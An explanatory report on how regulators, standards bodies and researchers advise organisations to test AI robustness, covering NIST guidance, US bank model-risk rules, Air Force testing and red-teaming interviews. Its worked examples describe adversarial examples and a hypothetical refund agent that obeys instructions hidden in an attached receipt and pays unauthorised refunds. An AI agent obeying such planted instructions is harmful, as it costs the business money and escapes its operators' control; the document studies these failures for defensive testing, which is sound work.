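# How organisations are advised to adopt robustness testing of AI systems, and how far they do

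## What robustness testing is and who advises organisations on it

Robustness testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The change may be accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner that produces images unlike those its image classifier was trained on. It may also be deliberate, as when fraudsters try out transactions until they find a kind that a bank's filter lets through. A high score on ordinary test data is little evidence of how a system will behave in either situation, so regulators, standards bodies and researchers advise organisations to make robustness testing routine. Organisations may agree with this advice, or promise to follow it, without doing so.

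### Accidents and attacks

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) essentially defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to keep specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. Somebody has to specify the acceptable behaviour beforehand, because no system copes with every change.

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and concluded that robustness was ill-defined. The general definition they took from the literature concerned errors in a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), not problems with its input, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens. Papers also differed on whether "performance" meant accuracy, precision or running time. Two suppliers who call a product robust may therefore have tested different things.

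Natural disturbances are unintended. They include image noise in poor light, blur, fog, a failing sensor and distribution shift, which is a difference between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Attacks are deliberate. Tocchetti and colleagues give an example of each from Tesla's driver-assistance software, which mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light in one case and went wrong because of stickers on the ground in another.

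The distinction affects how an organisation can test. It can estimate how often fog occurs on a given road and weight its tests to match. It has no such figure for attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever works and then repeats it. Adversarial testing, which uses inputs or actions chosen deliberately to make the system fail, therefore starts from a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy of attacks for comment in November 2026. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs (NIST, 2026).

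### The four parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a statement that a named system keeps stated behaviour under stated conditions, judged by a stated criterion. Take an image classifier on a factory line that sorts photographs of parts into sound and defective. With invented numbers, the claim might be: version 3.2 of the classifier labels at least 90% of the test photographs correctly after the testers add Gaussian noise (random variation that follows the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. It has four parts:

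- The system is version 3.2 of the classifier, without the camera or the software around it.
- The behaviour is giving the correct label.
- The condition is Gaussian noise of that strength on a named set of photographs.
- The acceptance criterion is 90%, which the team fixed before the test.

If f is the classifier, x a photograph, y its true label and e the noise, the claim is that f(x + e) = y for at least 90% of the photographs in the set. Each part helps prevent people from misleading themselves about the result. If the version number is missing, staff will go on quoting the result for a retrained model that nobody tested. A team that doesn't fix the criterion in advance can call almost any score a pass after seeing it.

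An image classifier that copes with noise may still fail on blur or fog, because noise adds fine grain to a picture, blur removes fine detail and fog flattens the contrast. Owotogbe and colleagues state as a general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. A good result under noise might give a team some reason for optimism about similar disturbances, but the team would have to run the other tests to find out.

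The gap is wider for deliberate attacks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. The weights are all the same size, but some are positive and some negative. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels, and the total typically moves in proportion to the square root of 150,528, or about 388. An attacker who knows the weights can push every term in the harmful direction, so the same amount of change per number moves the total in proportion to 150,528, about 388 times as far. Real neural networks are not simple sums, so this figure is only illustrative, but the example shows how a classifier could pass every noise test and still fail on a picture that looks unchanged to a person.

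Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input close to a valid one that produces a different output. Tocchetti and colleagues list three common measures of closeness: how many numbers differ between the two inputs, the straight-line distance between them, and the largest change to any single number. If an attack test finds no adversarial example within the permitted distance, one may still exist. For some models, formal verification can prove that none exists within a stated range.

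### Tests and audits

Suppose the factory's classifier scores 91.3% on the noisy photographs. This test result shows how one system behaved under one condition. An audit is a judgement on whether the evidence is enough to support the claim. An auditor would check whether the test photographs resemble those from the factory's own camera, whether the team set the 90% threshold before the test, and whether version 3.2 is the version now running. The auditor might accept that the 91.3% figure is correct and still find the claim unsupported.

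What an auditor can check depends on their access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. With outside-the-box access, the auditor may also see code, data, documentation and the developer's own evaluation results. In the factory example, answering the question about the 90% requires outside-the-box access, because querying the classifier cannot reveal when somebody chose a threshold.

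Audit evidence also has limits that a better auditor cannot remove. Failures can arise between components. For instance, a software update might change how the system resizes pictures before the classifier receives them, and a test of the model alone would miss that. Thorough testing can also take a lot of computing time, and its results become outdated as the data, the model and the surroundings change after release.

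Testing and auditing both serve assurance, a term for both justified confidence in a claim about a system and the work of gathering and communicating the evidence for it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. A test on its own covers only the measuring. Techniques that make a model more robust, such as training it on adversarial examples, are not tests, so a supplier who reports only having used them has not reported testing the model.

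### Language models and agents

Much of the vocabulary comes from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model writes text, and an agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that also uses tools to search, send messages, run code or change records. The four parts of a claim still apply, but each is harder to specify. The table compares the factory classifier with an imaginary agent that handles refund requests for a shop.

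| Part of the claim | Image classifier | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version of one model | The model, its standing instructions, its tools and the order database |
| Behaviour | The correct label | A reply that graders find acceptable, and no refund outside the shop's rules |
| Condition | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Misspelt and reworded requests, each repeated many times |
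| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% correct | At least 95% acceptable replies, and no unauthorised refund in any run |

Testers repeat each trial because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the agent goes wrong in one run out of fifty, a single trial will miss the fault 98% of the time. Fifty independent trials have about a 64% chance of catching it at least once, and around 150 are needed for a 95% chance.

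Many replies to a customer can be right, so testers need written grading rules and a person or another model to apply them. The grader's mistakes then affect the result. The size of a disturbance is also harder to measure for text than for images. Testers can increase image noise gradually, but adding the single word "not" to a request may reverse what the agent should do.

An agent that uses tools can fail through its actions as well as its text. It may write a polite and accurate reply after issuing a refund it had no authority to issue, so testers have to inspect both, preferably in a copy of the shop's systems where mistakes do no harm. Tools also give attackers new methods, such as hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. NIST's November draft concentrates on attacks against agents. Organisations often look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which people or software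 act as an opponent, usually with an open-ended brief. Red teaming is good at finding failures nobody had listed, but it needs a fixed set of conditions to produce a pass rate.

A model can also appear safe by refusing too much. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a set of test tools released in December and a public safety index that uses the same list of risks. NVIDIA says the index tests both harmful and legitimate requests, to check that stronger safeguards leave useful behaviour intact. NVIDIA is describing its own project, and its account does not show that the tests work well, but testing both kinds of request is sensible for any system that can decline to answer.

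### Who gives the advice, and with what force

The best-known general advice in the United States is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and includes an outcome under which executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Map establishes what the system is for, where it will operate and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Measure contains most of the testing, and Manage covers the decisions based on the results. NIST calls the checking as a whole TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

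NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* advises organisations, under its Measure function, to test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation, and to document the test sets, metrics and tools. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The organisation should demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, measure its performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and document how far the results generalise. It should also evaluate security and resilience, and note any risk that it will not or cannot measure. Under the Manage function, the organisation then decides whether to go ahead with deployment and documents the residual risk that remains after testing and repair. NIST's companion Playbook suggests also recording the metrics a team considered but did not use.

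*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework that contains the definitions, puts robustness under "valid and reliable", next to reliability, which means performing as required for a given time under given conditions. It puts adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data under "secure and resilient", where resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A team that reads only the first heading could therefore prepare for unusual conditions but overlook deliberate attacks. NIST also wants robust systems to limit harm in settings that nobody anticipated. No single robustness claim can cover such settings, because a claim applies only to the conditions it names. NIST leaves thresholds to human judgement, so an organisation can follow the framework closely and still set itself an easy test.

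Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was published in January 2023 and appears to be still the current version. In August 2026 NIST's website carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, none of which is central to robustness testing. NIST has added a profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026).

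Newer NIST documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "AI" with this term in federal usage. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a legal commentary, earlier documents keep their wording unless an agency amends them, and the order does not extend federal law to more technologies. A report such as the one behind NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is therefore about AI in the usual sense. That report covers attacks on systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

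Standards bodies supply agreed terms, test methods, management processes and, in some cases, performance thresholds. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." These kinds of standard are not interchangeable. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI, so complying with it does not show how any particular system performs in tests.

All of this advice is voluntary, so an organisation can ignore it without breaking a rule. Supervisory advice comes from a regulator that already oversees the organisation, such as a bank supervisor. It may not be law, but examiners can ask what the organisation did about it and press for changes. Binding requirements, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately robust, carry legal penalties. Governments also buy and use AI, and their purchasing contracts can require suppliers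 to follow a framework that is otherwise voluntary. Researchers cannot compel anyone, but they developed many of the methods that the other bodies recommend.

The steps that organisations are advised to take depend on one another. Somebody has to be responsible for the testing and able to hold back a release. That person needs a plan of which conditions the tests will cover, and a record of what the testers did and found. Any claim about reliability or security depends on that record, and a definite claim gives an outsider something to check.

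## Assigning responsibility for testing, review and release

Each task in robustness testing needs an owner. Somebody has to set the acceptance criteria, and somebody has to pay for the tests and run them. A person who did none of this should review the work. Developers then repair what failed, and a manager accepts the risk that remains. At any point, somebody may have to stop the release. NIST leaves each organisation to decide who is responsible for each task.

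### Six decisions in a medium-sized firm

In this example, the shop with the refund agent has 300 employees. A product manager and eight developers built the agent, and the product manager's targets include launching it before Christmas. Two testers work under a test lead, who reports to the chief technology officer. The finance department has a risk manager. The table shows one workable way to divide the decisions among these people.

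| Decision | Who decides | Who helps | Who should not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptance criteria | Head of customer service | Test lead, risk manager | Product manager |
| Funding and running tests | Chief technology officer (budget), test lead (tests) | Testers, developers | Product manager |
| Reviewing the tests | Risk manager | A data scientist from another team | Anyone who built or tested the agent |
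| Repairing failures | Product manager | Developers, with the test lead confirming each repair | The author of a repair, on whether it worked |
| Accepting residual risk | Chief operating officer, in writing | Risk manager | Product manager, test lead |
| Stopping a release | Test lead or risk manager, whom only the chief executive can overrule | Any employee who notices a problem | Product manager, on whether to overrule a stop |

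The head of customer service sets the criteria because that department answers the complaints and pays for wrongful refunds. The test lead advises on what the testers can measure. The chief technology officer funds the tests from a budget that the product manager cannot spend on features. The test lead is also responsible for containing the tests so that a trial agent never reaches real customers' accounts.

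The chief operating officer accepts the residual risk because the losses could fall on any part of the firm. In draft guidance on suppliers, American bank regulators treat accepting residual risk as one of four components of risk management and would let banks accept some risk that is impractical to reduce, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

Either the test lead or the risk manager can stop the launch alone, and stopping it is deliberately easier than restarting it. A nervous reviewer could therefore delay a sound product, so the firm might require a written reason for each stop and an answer from the chief executive within two working days.

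One person can sometimes be responsible for several decisions. The risk manager reviews the tests and can also stop the release, which works well because a reviewer who finds a serious fault should be able to act on it. Two roles conflict when doing one well gives a person a reason to do the other badly.

### What fails when roles conflict

Suppose the criteria are at least 95% acceptable replies and no unauthorised refund in any run. The testers send the agent 1,000 trial requests. Graders accept 938 of the replies (93.8%), and the agent issues an unauthorised refund in one run, so it fails both criteria.

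If the product manager also sets the criteria, they can easily find reasons to be lenient. The 93.8% result is close to 95%, human staff make mistakes too, and the refund was small. The product manager lowers the threshold to 93%, calls the refund a one-off and records a pass, perhaps sincerely believing that all of this is justified. The chief operating officer therefore never learns that there was a risk to accept.

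Even if the roles were separate, the agent might still go live. If the shop handles 40,000 refund requests a year, one unauthorised refund per 1,000 means about 40 a year, or £2,400 at £60 each. The chief operating officer could reasonably accept that loss, but the record would then show that the agent missed a criterion and who accepted it. The risk manager would also have had a chance to object that the number could exceed 40, because customers who discover the weakness will exploit it again.

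A test lead who reviews their own tests may not notice that they have misread a policy. Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days and the test lead misreads this as 60. The mistake goes into both the trial requests and the grading rules, so graders approve an agent that refunds a 45-day-old order. Running 10,000 trials instead of 1,000 would only repeat the error. A separate reviewer who reads the refund policy would probably catch it.

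A reviewer with a fresh view could catch many of the faults that the test lead overlooks. In a hypothetical case where the two work separately and each overlooks 20% of faults, only 4% get past both if their oversights are unrelated, but 20% still do if the reviewer shares all of the test lead's assumptions. Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between.

Checking repairs raises a similar difficulty. A developer might block the exact wording that produced the unauthorised refund, retest only that wording and mark the fault as fixed. The test lead, who didn't write the repair, has more reason to try twenty other wordings.

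Even a correct division of roles can fail if the people in them lack power. For example, a risk manager with the right to stop a release would find it hard to do so if the product manager wrote their annual appraisal.

### How bank supervisors describe good review

American banks have had official advice on these conflicts since 2011, because they rely on mathematical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly issued the advice, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

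The guidance concerns model risk, the potential for financial harm from using models. This is broader than robustness, since a bank can also lose money by using a sound model for the wrong purpose, but much of the advice applies directly to robustness. The agencies mention testing a model on data from outside the sample or period that developers used to build it, and monitoring it as clients and market conditions change, both of which can reveal distribution shift.

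At the centre of the guidance is effective challenge, a critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes at any stage from development to monitoring. The agencies set three conditions for the people who do it:

- They have the expertise to criticise the model competently.
- They are independent enough to stay objective.
- They have the standing and influence in the organisation to get changes made.

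Each condition rules out a reviewer whom the firm might otherwise choose, and whose work it could truthfully call a review. A risk manager who knows nothing about language models could check the paperwork but would miss a badly designed test, so the table adds a data scientist. A member of the product team would understand the tests but might not want to find fault with them. An outside consultant could be expert and independent but might achieve nothing if nobody had to answer the report.

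According to the Federal Reserve, a bank's internal auditors evaluate whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and whether staff carry out its policies. They should generally not repeat the work of developers or validators (the people who check that a model performs as expected). An internal auditor at the shop might therefore review the last ten releases rather than send the refund agent another 1,000 requests. The auditor would check when somebody set the criteria, whether anyone answered the reviewer's objections, and who accepted the remaining risk. If three of the ten reviews took place after launch, the auditor would report that as a finding even if all ten products worked.

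Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This is a useful option between full release and refusal. The shop could, for example, let its agent issue refunds of up to £20 while the review continues.

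### What the 2026 guidance asks of banks

The agencies say that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply with SR 26-2, although under a footnote they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank for letting developers approve their own models without arguing that the practice is unlawful or unsafe. This makes SR 26-2 weaker than supervisory advice often is, and it means that an absence of criticism is poor evidence that a bank follows the advice.

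The agencies also say that good validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management function. A bank can therefore validate its models well without a separate validation department, and having one isn't enough by itself. Developers may run tests with the model's users, as long as somebody else can challenge the result. They may not approve their own work, because effective challenge requires independence. The agencies mention conflicts of interest between the reporting lines of developers and validators.

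The expected effort varies with the size of the bank and the importance of the model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with significant model risk. The OCC clarified in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

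The agencies justify this flexibility on the grounds that a practice suited to one bank may be ineffective at another. The argument against it is that examiners lose a means of pressing for change. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the three agencies asking them to rescind policy updates that limit examiners' enforcement powers, because she thought the updates would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports her letter but does not link it specifically to SR 26-2. Neither side has much published evidence. The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback but give no figures for how often independent review caught a faulty model.

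### Generative AI and the promised consultation

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It covers other AI models, such as a bank's fraud classifier. For excluded systems, the agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls through their own risk management.

In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. There is no clear sign that they have issued the joint request. On 12 June CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as a plan. FedScoop reports that the FDIC published a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the FDIC's own examinations of banks' information technology.

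Examiners have been asking banks about AI under existing rules. CNA reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had "kill switches". By October the questions included what limits banks place on AI agents, how they approve agents' actions and how they can shut agents down, according to sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

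On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specific to AI. The framework has sixteen components, one covering testing and another covering internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026).

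The framework's account of human oversight is similar to effective challenge. A person who reviews an AI system's actions needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt them, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Capacity, which is not one of SR 26-2's three conditions, is easy to overlook. For example, an employee who approves 400 refunds in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who receives the test results on the afternoon before launch has no time to use their authority.

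The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that ordinary validation may be insufficient for systems that produce varying outputs, change often or run on another company's model. The OCC encourages testing with adversarial inputs and with similar prompts that might produce different behaviour. But the article explains that the framework creates no new requirements and is not a compulsory self-assessment, and Mayer Brown notes that most of it describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

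### A senior champion for the US Air Force

Bank supervisors concentrate on the people who review each model, while the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) considers who has the power to change testing across a whole organisation. The US Department of the Air Force had asked a committee of the Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how the department tests AI. The department has 75 years of experience in testing aircraft and weapons, with specialist staff and dedicated organisations. For AI, however, the committee found mostly improvised methods and no department-wide policy.

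The committee's main remedy was to name a general or senior civilian executive as the department's champion for AI test and evaluation. This person would have experience in AI and testing, report to the Secretary of the Air Force, and have the authority and resources to make changes throughout the department. The champion would also define the roles of the department's test organisations and ensure that each programme funds AI testing from the start. The committee offered the title only as an example and was open to separate champions for the Air Force and the Space Force.

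The National Academies' chapter *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) notes that nobody below the Secretary and the two service chiefs could order the necessary changes across the Department of the Air Force. In 2022 the department had given an existing commander the additional job of chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed this but judged that the post lacked the power to make changes on the scale required. It also advised against simply adding the role of testing champion to the chief data and AI officer's job, because testing needs its own expertise.

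The committee's evidence that a champion can work came from the Air Force, which a 2015 National Academies study had advised to make one senior person responsible for experimentation. General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, chose General Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a planning and experimentation group that reported directly to her. The committee called the result a great success and noted that the group was still at work. The precedent is encouraging, but it is one case, it concerned experimentation rather than testing, and the National Academies were judging the results of their own earlier advice.

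Seniority alone would also not enable a champion to provide effective challenge. A general who has to get AI into the field faster has a reason to prefer quick tests, much as the shop's product manager does. The champion's power is most useful for protecting budgets and settling disputes about roles, but individual systems still need reviewers with no stake in fielding them.

The committee recommended a permanent activity for red teaming AI systems, tests against the threats that the red teams uncover, and investment aimed at what they find. If a red team discovered that a painted pattern hides a vehicle from an image classifier, for instance, testers would try the pattern on the system in use. If the attack worked, the department would pay for a defence. The committee also wanted independent red teams to contribute to requirements and test design, which would involve them well before a system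 is finished.

The National Academies recommended AI education for everyone from generals to new recruits, with certificates where appropriate. They said the department should first find out what skills it has, then move people with the right expertise into testing and track them throughout their careers. It should also consider placing some of them in operational units.

It is unclear whether the Air Force appointed the champion or followed the advice on red teams and training. The National Academies' report is therefore evidence of what experts recommend, but not that organisations do it.

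### What red teamers in China reported

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides evidence about how testers fare inside organisations, based on interviews with 17 people in China about red teaming for generative AI. The team found participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers independently labelled a share of the transcripts and settled their disagreements in discussion. The team then grouped 266 labels into 31 categories.

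The 17 participants worked for technology companies, external red-teaming firms, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year of experience in red teaming, and two were women. Some of the study's counts cover 15 people rather than 17.

Testing usually started late. Eleven participants said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delayed launch, so managers had a reason not to want one. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

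Another tester's team attacked weather-prediction software and paused the sensors that fed it. Managers had liked the team's earlier work, which they thought they could use for publicity. But when the team exposed a flaw in the system's architecture that the defenders could not repair, managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The team had too little standing to get the flaw dealt with.

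Both testers worked for outside red-teaming firms, so organisational separation did not protect them. Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Working closely with developers caused a different problem. One participant said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training method, which makes their attacks predictable. He was a university researcher, so he may not have been describing his own experience inside a company. Management could also narrow the work. At a social media company, four colleagues each monitored a different set of keywords and kept their discussions to the assigned list.

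The study gives fewer examples of testers who benefited from their position in an organisation. One red teamer, who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation, used ChatGPT to write many versions of each false story. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team eventually led exercises that the defenders used to lead. University researchers also benefited because they could take findings directly to regulators, whose attention companies preferred to avoid. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because the safest firm would sacrifice customer experience and the least compliant one would attract the regulator.

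Ren and colleagues recommend that organisations begin red teaming early, when changes are cheaper and testers seem less disruptive, and continue it throughout development. They also suggest involving users and other outsiders, who may think of attacks that insiders miss. The interviews make this advice plausible but cannot show that it works. The sample is small and not random, everyone in it worked in China, and the researchers did not compare how many faults reached customers under different arrangements. The interviews are better evidence of how pressure on testers arises than of how common it is.

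### Separate teams or testers inside product teams

The main argument for a separate testing team is that its members can report bad results without harming their own product. They are also less likely to share the developers' assumptions. But a separate team often joins late and knows less about the system, and its report may be ignored. The testers who came under pressure in China were independent in this way.

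Testers inside a product team can find a fault the week it appears, when fixing it may take an hour. The National Academies favour much closer technical work between designers, testers and users for AI than for traditional weapons, partly because each update can change how an AI system behaves. But testers inside the product team depend on its manager for their workload and perhaps their promotion, and over time they may stop noticing things that would surprise an outsider.

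Much of the disagreement disappears if an organisation treats testing and review as separate jobs. Developers and testers can work together daily, provided that somebody outside the product's reporting line agrees the criteria beforehand, examines the results and can hold the release. This is consistent with the banking guidance, under which developers may test but others must be able to challenge them, and with the National Academies' combination of close technical work and independent red teams. No source here compares fault rates under the two structures, so the case for this arrangement rests on reasoning, official experience and a small set of interviews.

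How much separation an organisation needs depends on what could go wrong. A tool that suggests titles for internal memos hardly needs an independent reviewer. The refund agent needs one because it can spend money and strangers have a reason to manipulate it. An organisation should add more independence where failures are hard to reverse or where the people in charge of the launch have a lot to gain from it.

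The obvious objection to a separate team is its cost to a small firm. One full-time tester adds 5% to a development staff of twenty but a third to a staff of three. SR 26-2 makes allowances for size, and a firm of twelve people can get much of the benefit of a separate team without hiring anyone. A developer from another project could spend two days reviewing each major release. The founder could email the acceptance criteria to that reviewer before testing begins, which would put the threshold and the date on record. The firm might also pay an outside reviewer to examine its riskiest product.

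Small firms find it harder to give a reviewer the standing to object, because the founder often sells the product, sets the deadline and pays the reviewer. The founder can promise in writing not to launch until the reviewer's objections have been answered, though nobody can enforce the promise. If even that is impractical, the firm should record that no independent review took place, so that customers and later staff don't mistake the developers' own tests for one.

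## Planning and recording test coverage

To challenge a set of tests, a reviewer has to know what the testers tried and what they left out. Test coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or attack types that the tests exercised. It measures what the testers attempted, so a system could fail every test even with 100% coverage. It also depends on how the set is defined, since a short list is easy to cover in full.

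### From intended use to a test plan

Planning starts with what the system is for. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on TEVV, an organisation's needs shape its objectives and requirements, which in turn determine the tests. An early mistake therefore affects every later step. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to check a system's security but tests only the model, and so misses the infrastructure around it.

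The shop from the earlier examples might make the following decisions for its refund agent.

| Decision | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Answer refund requests by text chat, under a policy that allows refunds for 30 days |
| System boundary | The model, its instructions, the refund tool, the order database and the software that reads attachments |
| Disturbances | Wrong words, long conversations, orders close to the deadline |
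| Severity levels | No wrong words, one in twenty, or one in five |
| User groups | Fluent writers of English, learners of English, customers who dictate |
| Attack types | Instructions hidden in an attached receipt |
| Exclusions | Other languages; tampering with the model's training data |

The boundary of what is tested determines which faults the tests can find. The UK government's cross-departmental framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, distinguishes testing, which checks the whole system, including its data flows and interfaces, from evaluation, which assesses the model. The shop needs both, because testing the model alone would not reveal that the attachment software lets invisible text through.

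Severity levels have to be specific enough for another tester to reproduce, so the table gives rates instead of "some" and "many". A human employee should still be able to understand the request at the worst level, because a wrong answer to an unintelligible request reveals little about the agent. Where a policy has a cut-off, the plan needs levels on both sides of it.

The shop lists user groups separately because a good average can hide poor service to a small group. The UK framework warns that AI systems may assume that users read and write fluently, which excludes people with dyslexia or learning disabilities. It also suggests checking whether the data covers the expected situations, such as every region of the country and all of last year's major kinds of enquiry. Staff who answer complaints would be a good source for such a list.

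The attack types to test depend on the threat model, which for the shop assumes an attacker who can write messages and attach files but has no access to its code. A catalogue of attacks helps the testers avoid relying on memory, and they could use the index of attacks on agents in NIST's November draft taxonomy. The shop would probably find more types there to add to the one in the table, such as a customer claiming to be a member of staff.

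Each exclusion needs a reason and the name of the person who agreed to it. The shop excludes other languages because the agent should pass those conversations to staff, but it still has to test that the agent does so. It excludes tampering with training data because it bought its model and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it, but that risk remains. A plan that listed both exclusions only as "out of scope" would not show this difference.

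The amount of testing should depend on what could go wrong. Under the UK framework, a tool that corrects typing errors needs light checks, while a system that could endanger lives or determine people's legal rights may need formal verification or an external audit before release.

### Five factors and 243 combinations

A system may cope with each condition separately and fail when several occur together. NIST's outline describes a "combinatorial explosion" of situations that an organisation might want to test with limited time and money. The refund agent shows how quickly this happens, even with only five factors at three levels each:

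- Wrong words: none, light (one in twenty) or heavy (one in five).
- Customer: fluent, learner or dictating.
- Age of the order: up to 25 days, 26 to 30 days, or over 30 days.
- Length of the conversation: 1, 5 or 20 messages.
- Attachment: none, an ordinary receipt, or a receipt with hidden instructions.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Testing for a fault that occurs in one in fifty runs takes about 150 runs per combination, so the shop would need about 36,450 runs in total.

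Covering every pair of values, such as heavy errors together with a 20-message conversation, takes fewer tests. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, for a total of 90 pairs. There are also 10 ways to choose three factors, each with 27 triples of values, for a total of 270 triples. Every test sets all five factors, so it covers 10 pairs and 10 triples.

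The way testers choose the combinations matters a great deal. Many people would start from an ordinary request and change one factor at a time. This takes 11 tests, one for the ordinary request and two for each factor, and covers only 50 of the 90 pairs (56%). The ordinary request supplies 10 pairs and each change adds 4. With one more test, the shop can cover all 90:

| Test | Wrong words | Customer | Order age (days) | Messages | Attachment |
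|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fluent | Up to 25 | 20 | None |
| 2 | None | Learner | 26–30 | 1 | None |
| 3 | None | Dictating | Over 30 | 5 | Hidden instructions |
| 4 | Light | Fluent | 26–30 | 5 | None |
| 5 | Light | Learner | Over 30 | 20 | Receipt |
| 6 | Light | Dictating | Up to 25 | 1 | Receipt |
| 7 | Heavy | Fluent | Over 30 | 1 | Hidden instructions |
| 8 | Heavy | Learner | Up to 25 | 5 | Receipt |
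| 9 | Heavy | Dictating | 26–30 | 20 | Hidden instructions |
| 10 | Heavy | Dictating | Over 30 | 5 | None |
| 11 | None | Fluent | 26–30 | 20 | Receipt |
| 12 | Light | Learner | Up to 25 | 1 | Hidden instructions |

These 12 tests are 5% of the possible combinations and cover every pair. They also cover 117 of the 270 triples, or 43%. Each test contains 10 triples, but the total is 117 rather than 120 because tests 10, 11 and 12 each repeat one triple from an earlier test.

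Suppose the agent has a fault that causes an unauthorised refund only when three factors combine. In long conversations it loses track of its instruction to ignore commands in attachments, so it obeys a hidden command to pay. The refund is unauthorised only if the order is over 30 days old, because otherwise the customer was entitled to the money. The agent still passes all 12 tests, because none of them combines all three factors. Test 5 has an old order and a long conversation, but the receipt is ordinary. Tests 3 and 7 have old orders and hidden instructions, but the conversations are short. In test 9 the agent obeys the hidden command after 20 messages, but the order is still within the deadline, so the graders see a correct refund.

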